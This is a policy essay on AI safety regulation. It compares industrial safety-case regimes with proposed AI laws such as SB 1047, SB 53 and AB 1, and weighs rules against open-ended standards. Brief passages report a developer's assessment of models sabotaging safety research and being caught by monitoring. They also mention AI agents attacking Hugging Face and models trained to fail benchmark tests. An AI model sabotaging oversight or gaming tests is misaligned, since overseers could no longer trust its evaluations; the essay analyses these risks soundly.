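Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator was to set goals, and the operator, which knew its plant best, was to work out how to meet them.

A nuclear operator needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Standard licence conditions require safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning. The regulator can also require its consent before specific steps, such as loading fuel for the first time. Inspectors assess the safety case against published principles and judge whether the operator has reduced risks so far as is reasonably practicable. If they are not satisfied, the regulator can withhold consent, and it is a crime for the operator to proceed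 without it.

Safety cases became a legal requirement for the offshore oil and gas industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), the operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before starting work, and may not start until the competent authority accepts it. For oil and gas, that authority is HSE acting jointly with a government minister. HSE's *Safety Cases* page calls it the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

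The operator must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and consequences, and taken suitable measures to control the risks. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for inspectors on an earlier version of the rules, explains that "demonstrate" means "show" rather than "prove". A demonstration is deficient if, for example, the risk assessment is too weak to support decisions or if further precautions are reasonably practicable.

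If the authority refuses the case, the platform cannot operate. The operator can appeal to the minister, but the refusal stands in the meantime. Anyone who operates a platform without an accepted case can go to prison for up to two years.

Once its safety case is accepted, the operator must also follow the safety procedures in it, obtain acceptance for any material change, and review the whole case at least every five years. The authority can order revisions. If it does not accept them, it can suspend the case, which stops the platform from operating. A similar power would have little effect on an AI model whose weights people had already downloaded.

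### How the regulator's decision resolves doubt

The British test is no more precise than the standards in American AI bills. Two fully informed engineers can disagree about whether another precaution on a platform is reasonably practicable, and HSE describes acceptance as "a matter of professional judgement". But the operator gets the regulator's decision before it goes ahead. Under SB 1047, a developer unsure whether 300 trials were enough might have had to wait for a lawsuit to find out. Under a safety-case law, it would submit the 300 trials to the regulator, which might reply that the practice programs were too easy and ask for 3,000 harder trials. The developer could object to the cost, but by the end it would know what the regulator required for this model.

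The North Sea regime seems to have worked much like this at first. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reported that HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the end of November 1995 and refused none. But it accepted many of them only after operators committed to major improvements. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* described discussion between inspectors and operators as the main way to resolve questions.

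A record without refusals might also mean that the regulator was too lenient. The promised improvements are evidence against this, though they do not show how many dangers the inspectors missed. Refusals are also an incomplete measure of strictness because weak cases may never reach a final decision. HSE staff currently return a submission after an initial review if it is unlikely to be accepted.

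Resolving doubt in advance takes time. In December 2011 the nuclear regulator gave interim acceptance to a Westinghouse reactor design, the AP1000, with 51 issues unresolved. It gave final acceptance in March 2017, after a pause of several years at the company's request. Even the six months allowed offshore would be a heavy burden on AI developers that release several models a year. A legislature could let them submit only what had changed since the last accepted case, but the changes might well include a new model's most dangerous abilities.

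HSE warns in its guidance that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe", and inspectors rely on the information in the safety case without verifying it. Each acceptance also covers only one case, so other companies can predict the next decision only if they know the reasons for earlier ones. Buhl and colleagues point out that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, and suggest that regulators publish guidance and explain individual decisions.

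Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI partly because developers are few, mostly rich, and know more about their models than any official does. But they also say that regulators may want to wait until they can explain to developers what they expect. Until then, a legislature could require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to block a release, so that officials gained experience before their judgments became binding. If the regulator had that power from the start, the first applicants would face a duty about as unclear as "reasonable assurance", though they could ask the regulator to clarify it.

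### Do safety cases make systems safer?

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the probable cause of the fire, which was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards it listed unresolved when it handed over the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe. He also criticized the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for supporting work it had not properly checked.

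An AI developer could easily make the same mistake and assume that a new model is probably safe because the last one caused no disaster. Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod team did the work badly, and that Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the method rather than abandon it. He proposed shorter documents called "risk cases", which the Ministry of Defence later rejected. The reply is fair, but QinetiQ's part in the affair shows that an independent reviewer offers little protection if nobody expects it to find anything.

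Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more fundamental objection in 2011. She wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts try to show the system is unsafe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about researchers who write safety cases for AI.

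Listing defeaters is one remedy for this bias, and having a separate team attack the argument is a better one. But that team and the team that wrote the argument usually work for the same company, which wants to release its product. Review by a regulator, which has no product to release, is probably the best protection, provided the regulator checks more than it would under HSE's guidance. Inspectors on an oil platform can at least look at the equipment, but an AI regulator that accepted a developer's test results without repeating any of them would learn little about whether the tests were fair.

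There is little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge that industries have adopted it because it seems sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. The most encouraging figure comes from an official 1995 evaluation in the North Sea, which estimated that safety cases had reduced the average risk to an individual by about 70 percent. The evaluators based this estimate on a sample of operating companies' figures, and those companies had some reason to think the new system worthwhile because they had already spent a great deal on it.

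In 2011, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the American law professor Rena Steinzor argued that the United States should not adopt Britain's offshore safety-case regime. She objected that British safety cases are largely confidential, whereas American regulation depends on public documents that outsiders can challenge, and that American offshore regulators had too few staff to question what oil companies told them. Both objections apply to AI. A legislature could answer the first by requiring developers to publish their safety cases, except for dangerous details and trade secrets. The second may be easier to answer for AI than for oil because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to review, but it would have to compete with those companies for experts.

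Goemans and colleagues suggest calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves by assigning a probability to each claim and combining the probabilities. Suppose a case depends on ten claims and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent. But it could be as high as 95 percent if they all depend on the same assumption, or as low as 50 percent if each would fail in different circumstances. Reviewers would therefore have to judge how the claims are related as well as how likely each one is.

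In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with examples that gave plausible answers. Graydon and Holloway found other examples that gave implausible ones, and concluded that nobody should recommend the methods for decisions about critical systems without further validation. For now, a law that required "95 percent confidence" in a whole safety case would only appear precise.

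### How AI safety cases differ from older ones

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. An aircraft engine is safe, the paper says, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, and testing how it withstands a bird strike is only one step among many. AI researchers have instead mostly started with a finished model and argued that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong.

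Where safety cases are established practice, engineers list hazards at the start of a project and try to eliminate each one. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful, and record what they did. Someone then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk, and the engineers keep the document up to date until the system goes out of use. For a model that might help people make weapons, Feakins and colleagues would expect the case to cover choices about training data, further training to make the model refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring after release.

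Feakins and colleagues also criticize individual arguments. Goemans and colleagues support their claim about new kinds of cyberattack with plans to watch for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. They are right, because the plans describe what the developer would do about an attack but don't explain why the remaining risk would be acceptable.

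Their broader criticism is harder to apply to AI. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues had already recommended building a safety case during development and updating it after release. An engine maker can also predict much of an engine's behaviour from its design, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training data and methods. Tests of the finished model will therefore have to count for more than they do in aviation, even if developers keep perfect records of their earlier decisions.

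The more important difference for legislators is that frontier AI, as Feakins and colleagues note, has no settled body of regulations and standards comparable to those in industries such as carmaking. Carmakers can derive detailed safety requirements from an international standard, ISO 26262. A statute that simply required "a safety case" would therefore give an AI developer much less guidance than the same words would give an oil company. Experts might also disagree about whether a document qualified as a safety case. Feakins and colleagues consider a justification written only after development insufficient, but much of the existing work on AI takes that form.

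If safety depends on decisions made during development, a law that requires a safety case only at release may require it too late. Offshore operators must notify the regulator of a platform's design early enough to take its comments into account. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that developers might have to submit a structured case before a frontier training run, and that regulators might eventually have to approve the run. This would bring back part of the catch-22 that opponents saw in SB 1047, because developers would have to make the case for a model that does not yet exist.

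### What developers publish now

The leading developers already publish long documents about the risks of their models. Most include results from tests for dangerous abilities, a comparison of those results with the company's own thresholds, and a description of safeguards. Google DeepMind published such a report with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI includes similar material in the "system cards" for its models.

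These documents used to rest mainly on inability arguments, which began to fail in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it said it could not clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added stricter safeguards and published a report on them. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons when it released ChatGPT Agent in July. Buhl and colleagues had expected developers to need other arguments as models improved. Those arguments require more judgment, because a reviewer has to consider how well the safeguards will withstand attackers as well as what the model can do.

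Anthropic came closer to a full safety case in October 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company described several ways this might happen, such as a model interfering with safety research, and argued that each was unlikely based on the model's capabilities, its apparent goals or the company's monitoring. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and that month it made regular risk reports part of its safety framework.

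A risk report has one advantage over a safety case because its authors can conclude that the danger is high. But "very low" was Anthropic's own description of the risk, there was no outside limit to compare it with, and the company could keep using the model without METR's agreement.

As of December 2026, no law in force on frontier models requires a safety case by name. The closest equivalent is the report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send to the AI Office, but they can release a model without waiting for the office to accept the report.

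A company's own promises could still make a safety case a legal duty in California. Google DeepMind's framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain danger thresholds. The state could in principle enforce that commitment under SB 53 while the company keeps it in the framework.

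## Arguments for and against open-ended standards

Most American AI safety bills leave developers to interpret words like "reasonable", and a court may later decide that they were wrong. Critics of SB 1047 said this uncertainty would deter companies from useful work. Supporters answered that more precise wording would make the law worse. Neither side had much evidence about how AI companies behave under uncertain law. But many of their predictions depended on which companies the bill covered and who could sue them, and readers can mostly find this in its text.

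### The case against open-ended duties

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Developers cannot tell in advance whether they are complying.
2. That uncertainty deters useful work, most of all by small companies and developers of open models.
3. Officials gain discretion that they may abuse.
4. Legislators should therefore impose precise duties or none.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that the bill created a "huge gray zone". He imagined a developer releasing a model with safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable. A few years later, after opinions about AI had shifted, a prosecutor might persuade a jury that the safeguards had been inadequate. Ng was right that a developer could not rule this out, and experiments on hindsight make the worry more credible. But he also wrote of a "conviction", although failing to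 take proper safeguards would have led to a civil case, not a criminal one. The criminal charge that critics feared was perjury, which requires a knowing lie.

Chamber of Progress quotes a hypothetical from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center. A skilled hacker who speaks broken English asks a model for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. The hacker writes all the malicious code himself. Ball worried that prosecutors might investigate the developer for perjury. That is unlikely. What counts as having "materially enabled" an attack was open to argument, but a court would probably not have found that the model had done so here, since the hacker could have got such an email almost anywhere.

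Andreessen Horowitz objected that even the definition of artificial intelligence was vague, because it left "outputs", "influence" and "environments" undefined. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, claimed that the bill might cover Google's search algorithm. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the cost and computing thresholds excluded ordinary software. He was right, because a search algorithm that did not take $100 million and 10^26 operations to train would be excluded even if it counted as AI.

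Developers could tell fairly well whether the bill covered them, but not always whether their tests and safeguards were good enough. Part of the second problem came from unsettled science rather than the bill's wording. Democrats on the House Science Committee called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", and legislators would have had to choose among testing methods that experts dispute in order to write an exact standard.

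### Small companies and open models

Andreessen Horowitz accepted that lawsuits could clarify the bill over time, but predicted a "chilling effect in the short-term", the period in which it thought AI development would matter most. It said startups would suffer more than large companies because startups spend most of their money on computing power and would have to hire outside lawyers.

The $100 million threshold answers much of this objection. It concerned the cost of training one model, not a company's total funding, so Andreessen Horowitz's reply that several startups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million does not show that the bill would have covered them. For a company that spends $100 million on a single model, a $1 million legal opinion adds 1 percent to the cost. The firm had a better point about retrained models, which the bill at that time covered based on computing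 power alone. The final version added a minimum retraining cost of $10 million, so a small company that spent less than that adapting someone else's model would have been exempt from the bill's safety duties.

Critics also said the bill would help large technology companies by burdening their smaller rivals. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that none of these companies publicly supported the bill, and that all the major AI developers either lobbied against it or belonged to organizations that did.

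The bill could still have hurt small developers indirectly. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) quotes a commentary by Fei-Fei Li, who warned that the bill would harm those "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants". Many small developers build on models that large companies publish, and they would lose out if those companies stopped publishing. In an August letter to Wiener, available on the House Science Committee Democrats' website, Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. Meta had blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, so this is some of the better evidence that uncertainty deters releases, although Meta's main difficulty was with privacy law.

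The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB 1047*, published by the think tank R Street, says that researchers need open models to study how AI works and how to make it safer. Losing access to these models would hinder that research, but even a perfectly clear ban on publishing dangerous models would have this effect. Much of the harm that critics predicted for open models would have come from the strictness of the duty. Vagueness adds to that harm when it leads a company to withhold a model that the law would have allowed.

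Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk in their official statements, which would make the statements less informative. It cited research finding that, beyond a certain point, more financial disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. A vague duty to describe risks seems likely to have this effect, though a state could reduce it by asking developers to rank the risks by importance.

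### How much power officials would have had

Ng warned that an unelected five-member board could "dictate standards to developers" and would be an easy target for lobbyists. Andreessen Horowitz objected that, from 2027, the Frontier Model Division could change the definition of a covered model with "unchecked discretion". These criticisms were partly justified in July 2024, but less so after a board replaced the division in August. That board could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar minimums, and developers would not have had to follow its guidance on preventing harm.

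Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Chamber of Progress also quotes, said open-source developers would "cast themselves on the mercy of regulators". But the state would have had to convince a court. If a governor had wanted to punish a company over a humiliating picture of him that its model had produced, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the picture was a harm comparable to mass casualties or a $500 million cyberattack, which would have been nearly hopeless.

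Even a weak lawsuit by the state can pressure a company, which might disable its image generator to avoid months of litigation. An open-ended duty increases this pressure because the company's lawyers cannot promise that the state will lose. SB 1047 limited this danger by listing the harms it covered, but its catch-all for other grave harms left officials some discretion.

Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill did not explain "reasonable assurance" and that even nonbinding official guidelines could become evidence against open-source developers who departed from them. These complaints are hard to satisfy together, because a company that wants to know what is reasonable before it goes to court needs published guidance, and that guidance will not help much unless courts consider it.

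### Would having no statute be clearer?

Some critics preferred precise laws on other subjects. Ng said he would welcome standard watermarks for AI-generated content and a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Andreessen Horowitz argued that a new law on catastrophic harm was unnecessary because criminal law already covers biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

Those criminal laws mainly address the attacker. An injured person suing the developer would usually have to rely on negligence law, so developers still face a "reasonable" care standard without SB 1047. Wiener made this point in his July letter, adding that anyone injured could already sue, while only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts often prevent negligence claims over software. But that applies to customers' financial losses, and someone poisoned by a stranger has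 no contract with the developer.

The bill would still have added to developers' legal risk, because the state could have sued even if no one had been injured. Wiener obscured this by writing that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. The bill's text at the time allowed suits before any harm, which Anthropic objected to three weeks later.

### The case for open-ended duties

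Supporters of SB 1047 and similar laws made or relied on these claims:

1. Safety methods change faster than legislatures can amend statutes.
2. Precise rules encourage companies to do the minimum, and soon go out of date.
3. Companies in other industries manage under duties to act reasonably.
4. The few companies covered know enough to judge what is reasonable.

Lofgren objected that the standards SB 1047 relied on did not yet exist. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed to draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a month earlier. He argued that the bill could "robustly evolve over time" by referring to such guidance and to industry practice. He added that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass a law. That justifies starting with imperfect standards, but the bill's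 requirements would keep up with the technology only if somebody kept improving the guidance. If a draft never became final, courts would have to decide how much weight to give it.

A precise rule can be evaded or become outdated. Suppose a statute required every developer to test its model on the same 200 biology questions and withhold any model that got more than 120 right. A developer could train its model to fail those questions while leaving it nearly as useful to a terrorist. A few years later, harmless models might get more than 120 right because the questions had become easy, and the rule would keep them all off the market. Ziosi likewise warns that responding too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies". But a duty of care can also encourage minimal effort if courts ask only whether a company did as much as its competitors, and some precise rules age well, such as a 72-hour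 deadline for reporting an incident, which would be just as clear after ten years.

*AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, an essay supporting SB 1047, concedes that the bill left some uncertainty about compliance. It argues that a flexible duty suits AI safety because "there aren't bright lines" in the field. British employers have worked under a similarly flexible standard, "reasonably practicable", since 1974, but they can learn what it means from inspectors, published guidance and decades of prosecutions. SB 1047 would have started without most of these.

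The leading developers plausibly know more than anyone else about their models. According to the essay, they spend billions of dollars a year on development and have invested heavily in safety research. Under SB 53, as Ziosi describes it, the government trusts companies to design their own safety practices and checks their claims.

But a company may know how dangerous its model is and still not act on that knowledge. Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, said in November that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Outside experts face commercial pressures too. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors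 were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

### Vague duties can protect companies

People who want stricter regulation have their own reason to distrust open-ended wording: the state usually has to prove a violation, which is hard if nobody has defined what compliance requires. Suppose the attorney general accuses a developer of careless testing, and respected experts on each side disagree about whether the tests were normal or poor. If the judge can't decide between them, the developer wins.

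The Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support, since a state official concluded that it had not triggered SB 53's reporting duty even though the wording left room for doubt. Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

Industry critics predict that a vague law will make companies too cautious, while safety advocates predict that companies will not be cautious enough. Law and economics scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in 1986 that either can happen. Suppose a developer faces a possible $100 million penalty and could spend $20 million on extra tests. If the tests would cut its chance of being penalized from 50 to 20 percent, its expected penalty falls by $30 million, so it pays for them even if the law doesn't require them. If courts are so unpredictable that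 the tests would cut the chance only to 45 percent, the expected penalty falls by only $5 million, so the developer skips them even if a careful company would run them.

On this account, slight uncertainty about the standard can make companies safer than the law requires, but great uncertainty can make them less safe. Vagueness may also reward less careful companies, since a cautious developer delays its model while a bolder competitor releases one and expects to win in court. Legislators could reduce the protection that vagueness gives developers, without defining the standard more precisely, by making developers prove that they took reasonable care, much as British law does with employers.

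### Comparing the costs of rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor and economist Louis Kaplow, offers a way to compare the costs of rules and standards, whereas the debate so far has treated precision as good or bad in general. In Kaplow's account, officials work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards.

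He treated complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A rule can prescribe different tests for ten kinds of model, and a court can apply a standard by asking one crude question. Critics who call rules too rigid are often comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because officials first have to research what it should require, but a standard takes more work each time someone applies it, because that person has to work out what it means. A company applies a standard when it takes legal advice before releasing a model, so a law can be applied many times without a lawsuit.

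Suppose a rule costs $30 million to write and $1 million per application, while a standard costs $5 million to write and $3 million per application. For *n* applications, the costs in millions are equal when:

30 + *n* = 5 + 3*n*, which gives *n* = 12.5

The rule is cheaper than the standard above 12.5 applications. With 10 applications, the rule costs $40 million and the standard $35 million. With 20, the rule costs $50 million and the standard $65 million.

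The number of releases matters more than the number of developers in choosing between a rule and a standard, so having few developers does not necessarily favour a standard. If three companies each release one model a year, the rule takes more than four years to pay for itself. If five companies each release four models a year, the rule is applied 20 times a year and pays for itself in about seven and a half months.

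Fast progress pulls the other way, because officials may have to rewrite the rule. With 20 applications a year, the costs over two years would be:

| How often officials rewrite the rule | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $70 million | $125 million |
| Once a year | $100 million | $125 million |
| Every six months | $160 million | $125 million |

On these figures, the rule has to last about nine months to be cheaper than an open-ended standard. A reporting deadline would easily last that long, but a list of required tests for dangerous abilities might not. The comparison therefore favours rules for some duties and open-ended standards for others within the same law.

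A court decision can also turn a standard into something close to a rule. Once a judge has settled what the standard requires, later companies can follow the decision cheaply. If that cut the cost of applying the standard to $1 million, the standard would cost less overall than even a rule that never needed rewriting, provided the decision came within the first 12 applications, or roughly seven months at 20 applications a year. Lawsuits usually take longer, and the decision might be out of date by the time it came.

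These calculations leave out mistakes, which could matter more than legal costs when the potential harm is catastrophic. Suppose an outdated rule adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that a release causes a $1 billion disaster. That adds an expected $1 million to the cost of each application of the rule, and the break-even point doubles to 25. Standards cause mistakes too. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to learn what the law requires, and to follow it, when finding out is cheap. Large AI companies can afford legal advice, but the Hand formula's problems suggest that their lawyers may still be unable to give a confident answer.

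### How positions had changed by late 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but in November 2026 he asked Congress to adopt California's proposed framework of binding standards or treat it as a minimum. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes Newsom's September order as a "change of tune" after the attacks by AI agents. Becerra promised to work on legislation as soon as he takes office in January.

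Developers have also changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. Anthropic argued in 2024 that each company should decide what to put in its own safety protocol. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Anthropic now welcomes the state's attention to independent evaluation, though this does not mean it endorses every recommendation. Several industry leaders also endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown in AI development. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy".

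Companies may have commercial reasons to support binding duties, since a developer that already pays for careful testing gains if its competitors have to pay for it too. Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 53 turned companies' voluntary promises into law to create "a level playing field".

Vagueness was probably not the main obstacle for the officials and companies that changed their minds, because the evidence of danger changed between 2024 and 2026 while the word "reasonable" became no clearer.

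Some of the November recommendations are precise. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Other recommendations give officials more discretion than SB 1047 did. The state could revoke the licenses of auditors who were not independent or skilled enough, and order the shutdown of systems it considered dangerous if a company refused to contain them. The critics' warning about official power therefore applies more strongly to these proposals than to the bill they defeated, particularly if a shutdown order takes effect before a court can review it.

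### Which objections are really about vagueness?

A critic who objects only to a standard's vagueness should accept an equally strict duty in exact words. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so in 2024, when amendments won its cautious support, though it had asked for weaker enforcement as well as different wording.

Andreessen Horowitz would probably have opposed a precise version of the bill too. The firm also argued in its letter that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, duplicated existing law and would drive companies out of California. Wiener had invited the firm to suggest clearer wording a month earlier, but its 14-page reply contained none. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that the firm also told people the bill would require developers to prove their models couldn't possibly be misused, contrary to its text.

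ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that Y Combinator's founders complained both that the bill's terms were vague and that its specific computing threshold might soon become arbitrary. Each complaint is reasonable alone, but together they leave a drafter very little room and suggest that the founders' main objection was to regulating models at all. The National Venture Capital Association was more direct in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), which criticized the bill for "broadly regulating AI technology".

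People who oppose all regulation of AI models can still be right that a phrase is unclear, as Andreessen Horowitz was about "reasonable assurance". Their motives matter mainly to a legislator deciding whether better drafting would gain their support.

Supporters can also use open-ended words to avoid an argument. Legislators who could never agree on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster is too high can all vote to prohibit "unreasonable risk". A court then has to decide how much danger the public should accept, and calling the wording flexible does not explain why a court should decide that.

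## Ways to make a standard more definite

Drafters can keep a word like "reasonable" and still make it easier to apply by attaching numbers, having an agency explain what it expects, holding each developer to its own written promises, or naming someone to decide doubtful cases before a court does. Numbers remove judgment from part of the law, while the other methods mostly give the judgment to someone else, so their value depends on who that is and what evidence they have.

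### Numbers that stand in for danger

A compute threshold, such as SB 53's 10^26 operations, specifies in advance which models a law covers, but not how safe they have to be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after his veto, treated computing power as only an "initial filter" because it does not reflect how people use a model, according to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

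In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), Charlie Bullock and colleagues at LawAI warned that a technical threshold can stop tracking the risk that legislators chose it to represent. This happens mainly because developers learn to do more with less computing power. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, by about December 2027 a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

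Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would lower California's threshold to 10^25 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate, this would roughly restore the law's original reach at the end of 2027, after which coverage would start to shrink again. If progress has sped up since 2024, coverage would shrink sooner.

A fixed number can also come to cover too much. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under American export controls on high-performance computers, and the government had to raise the limit. Fixed numbers in AI rules face the same problem as computing gets cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. AB 1 would partly deal with this by reserving its strongest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

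SB 53 uses annual revenue as a proxy, but research spending is probably a better one. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing would escape most of SB 53's duties but not AB 1's. However, the accounting rules for revenue are long established, whereas a company could dispute which of its engineers work on "frontier" research. Drafters often face this choice because the quantities most closely related to the danger tend to be the hardest to measure.

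Training thresholds also leave out what happens after training. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a threshold that counts only training is the same whether one copy of a model is running or 700.

The usual remedy is to let someone update the threshold. Under SB 53, a state department advises the legislature on the law's scope from 2027, but only the legislature can change that scope. Bullock and colleagues preferred to leave the details to an agency, which can act faster. SB 1047 took that approach, and Andreessen Horowitz objected to the discretion it gave officials. The objection has some merit, since a company planning a two-year project needs to know whether the threshold will change before the project ends.

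SB 27, the other bill introduced on December 7, would use numbers to measure a developer's effort. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state could require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing resources to reducing risk, and could limit how much they use for frontier research. An auditor could check a 10 percent minimum much more easily than "reasonable care". But a company might meet the minimum by running wasteful experiments or by relabelling ordinary work as risk reduction, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, expects "very good objections" to its main provisions.

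### Guidance and technical standards

A legislature can state a duty in general words and have an agency explain how to meet it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, makes the general case for this approach. It places legal requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe", to rules, such as one that prescribes a particular test. It recommends that regulation of frontier AI start near the principles end and move towards rules.

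Schuett and colleagues base their argument on the assumptions that people understand the risks poorly, safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to improve them. If all three hold, a detailed rule written now would probably prescribe the wrong thing. They therefore wanted regulators to supervise closely how developers apply the principles, and to build up their own expertise quickly. Without that supervision, developers would have little guidance beyond the word "safe".

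Guidance works best on questions that come up repeatedly. Suppose a developer argues that its model is harmless because it failed every test for dangerous capabilities. An agency could announce that it will accept this argument only if outside testers retrained the model on examples of successful attacks before testing it, and reported how many of their trials were independent. Developers would then know a good deal about how sure they have to be, though the guidance would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

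The legal effect of guidance matters as much as its content. Andreessen Horowitz worried that official guidelines might count against developers who departed from them. British workplace law offers a sensible way to address this. Breaking an approved code of practice is not itself an offence, but an employer who departs from the code and is prosecuted must show that it met its legal duty in some other way. Employers can therefore follow the code for certainty or use a better method and defend it.

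SB 53 gives technical standards much less force. It requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, so a developer that has adopted hardly any of a standard can comply by disclosing that.

Standards also take time to write. European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The people best qualified to write a standard for frontier models mostly work for the companies it would govern. They know what is feasible, but they have a reason to settle on what their employers already do.

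### Holding developers to their own frameworks

SB 53 avoids some of this delay by holding each developer to its own safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that completes at least 40 of 100 laboratory tasks until outside testers have spent 1,000 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. If the model completes 45 tasks and the developer releases it after 200 hours of testing, a court can find a breach without deciding what is reasonable. If the developer promises only to "consider additional safeguards as appropriate", the same release would probably not be a breach.

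Frameworks so far contain more of the second kind of promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it decides whether they are too high, what it does to reduce them, and who in the company is responsible. On having a dedicated risk executive, for example, Anthropic scored 75 percent, three companies scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without details, and the median company scored zero. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion would score 54 percent overall.

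| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

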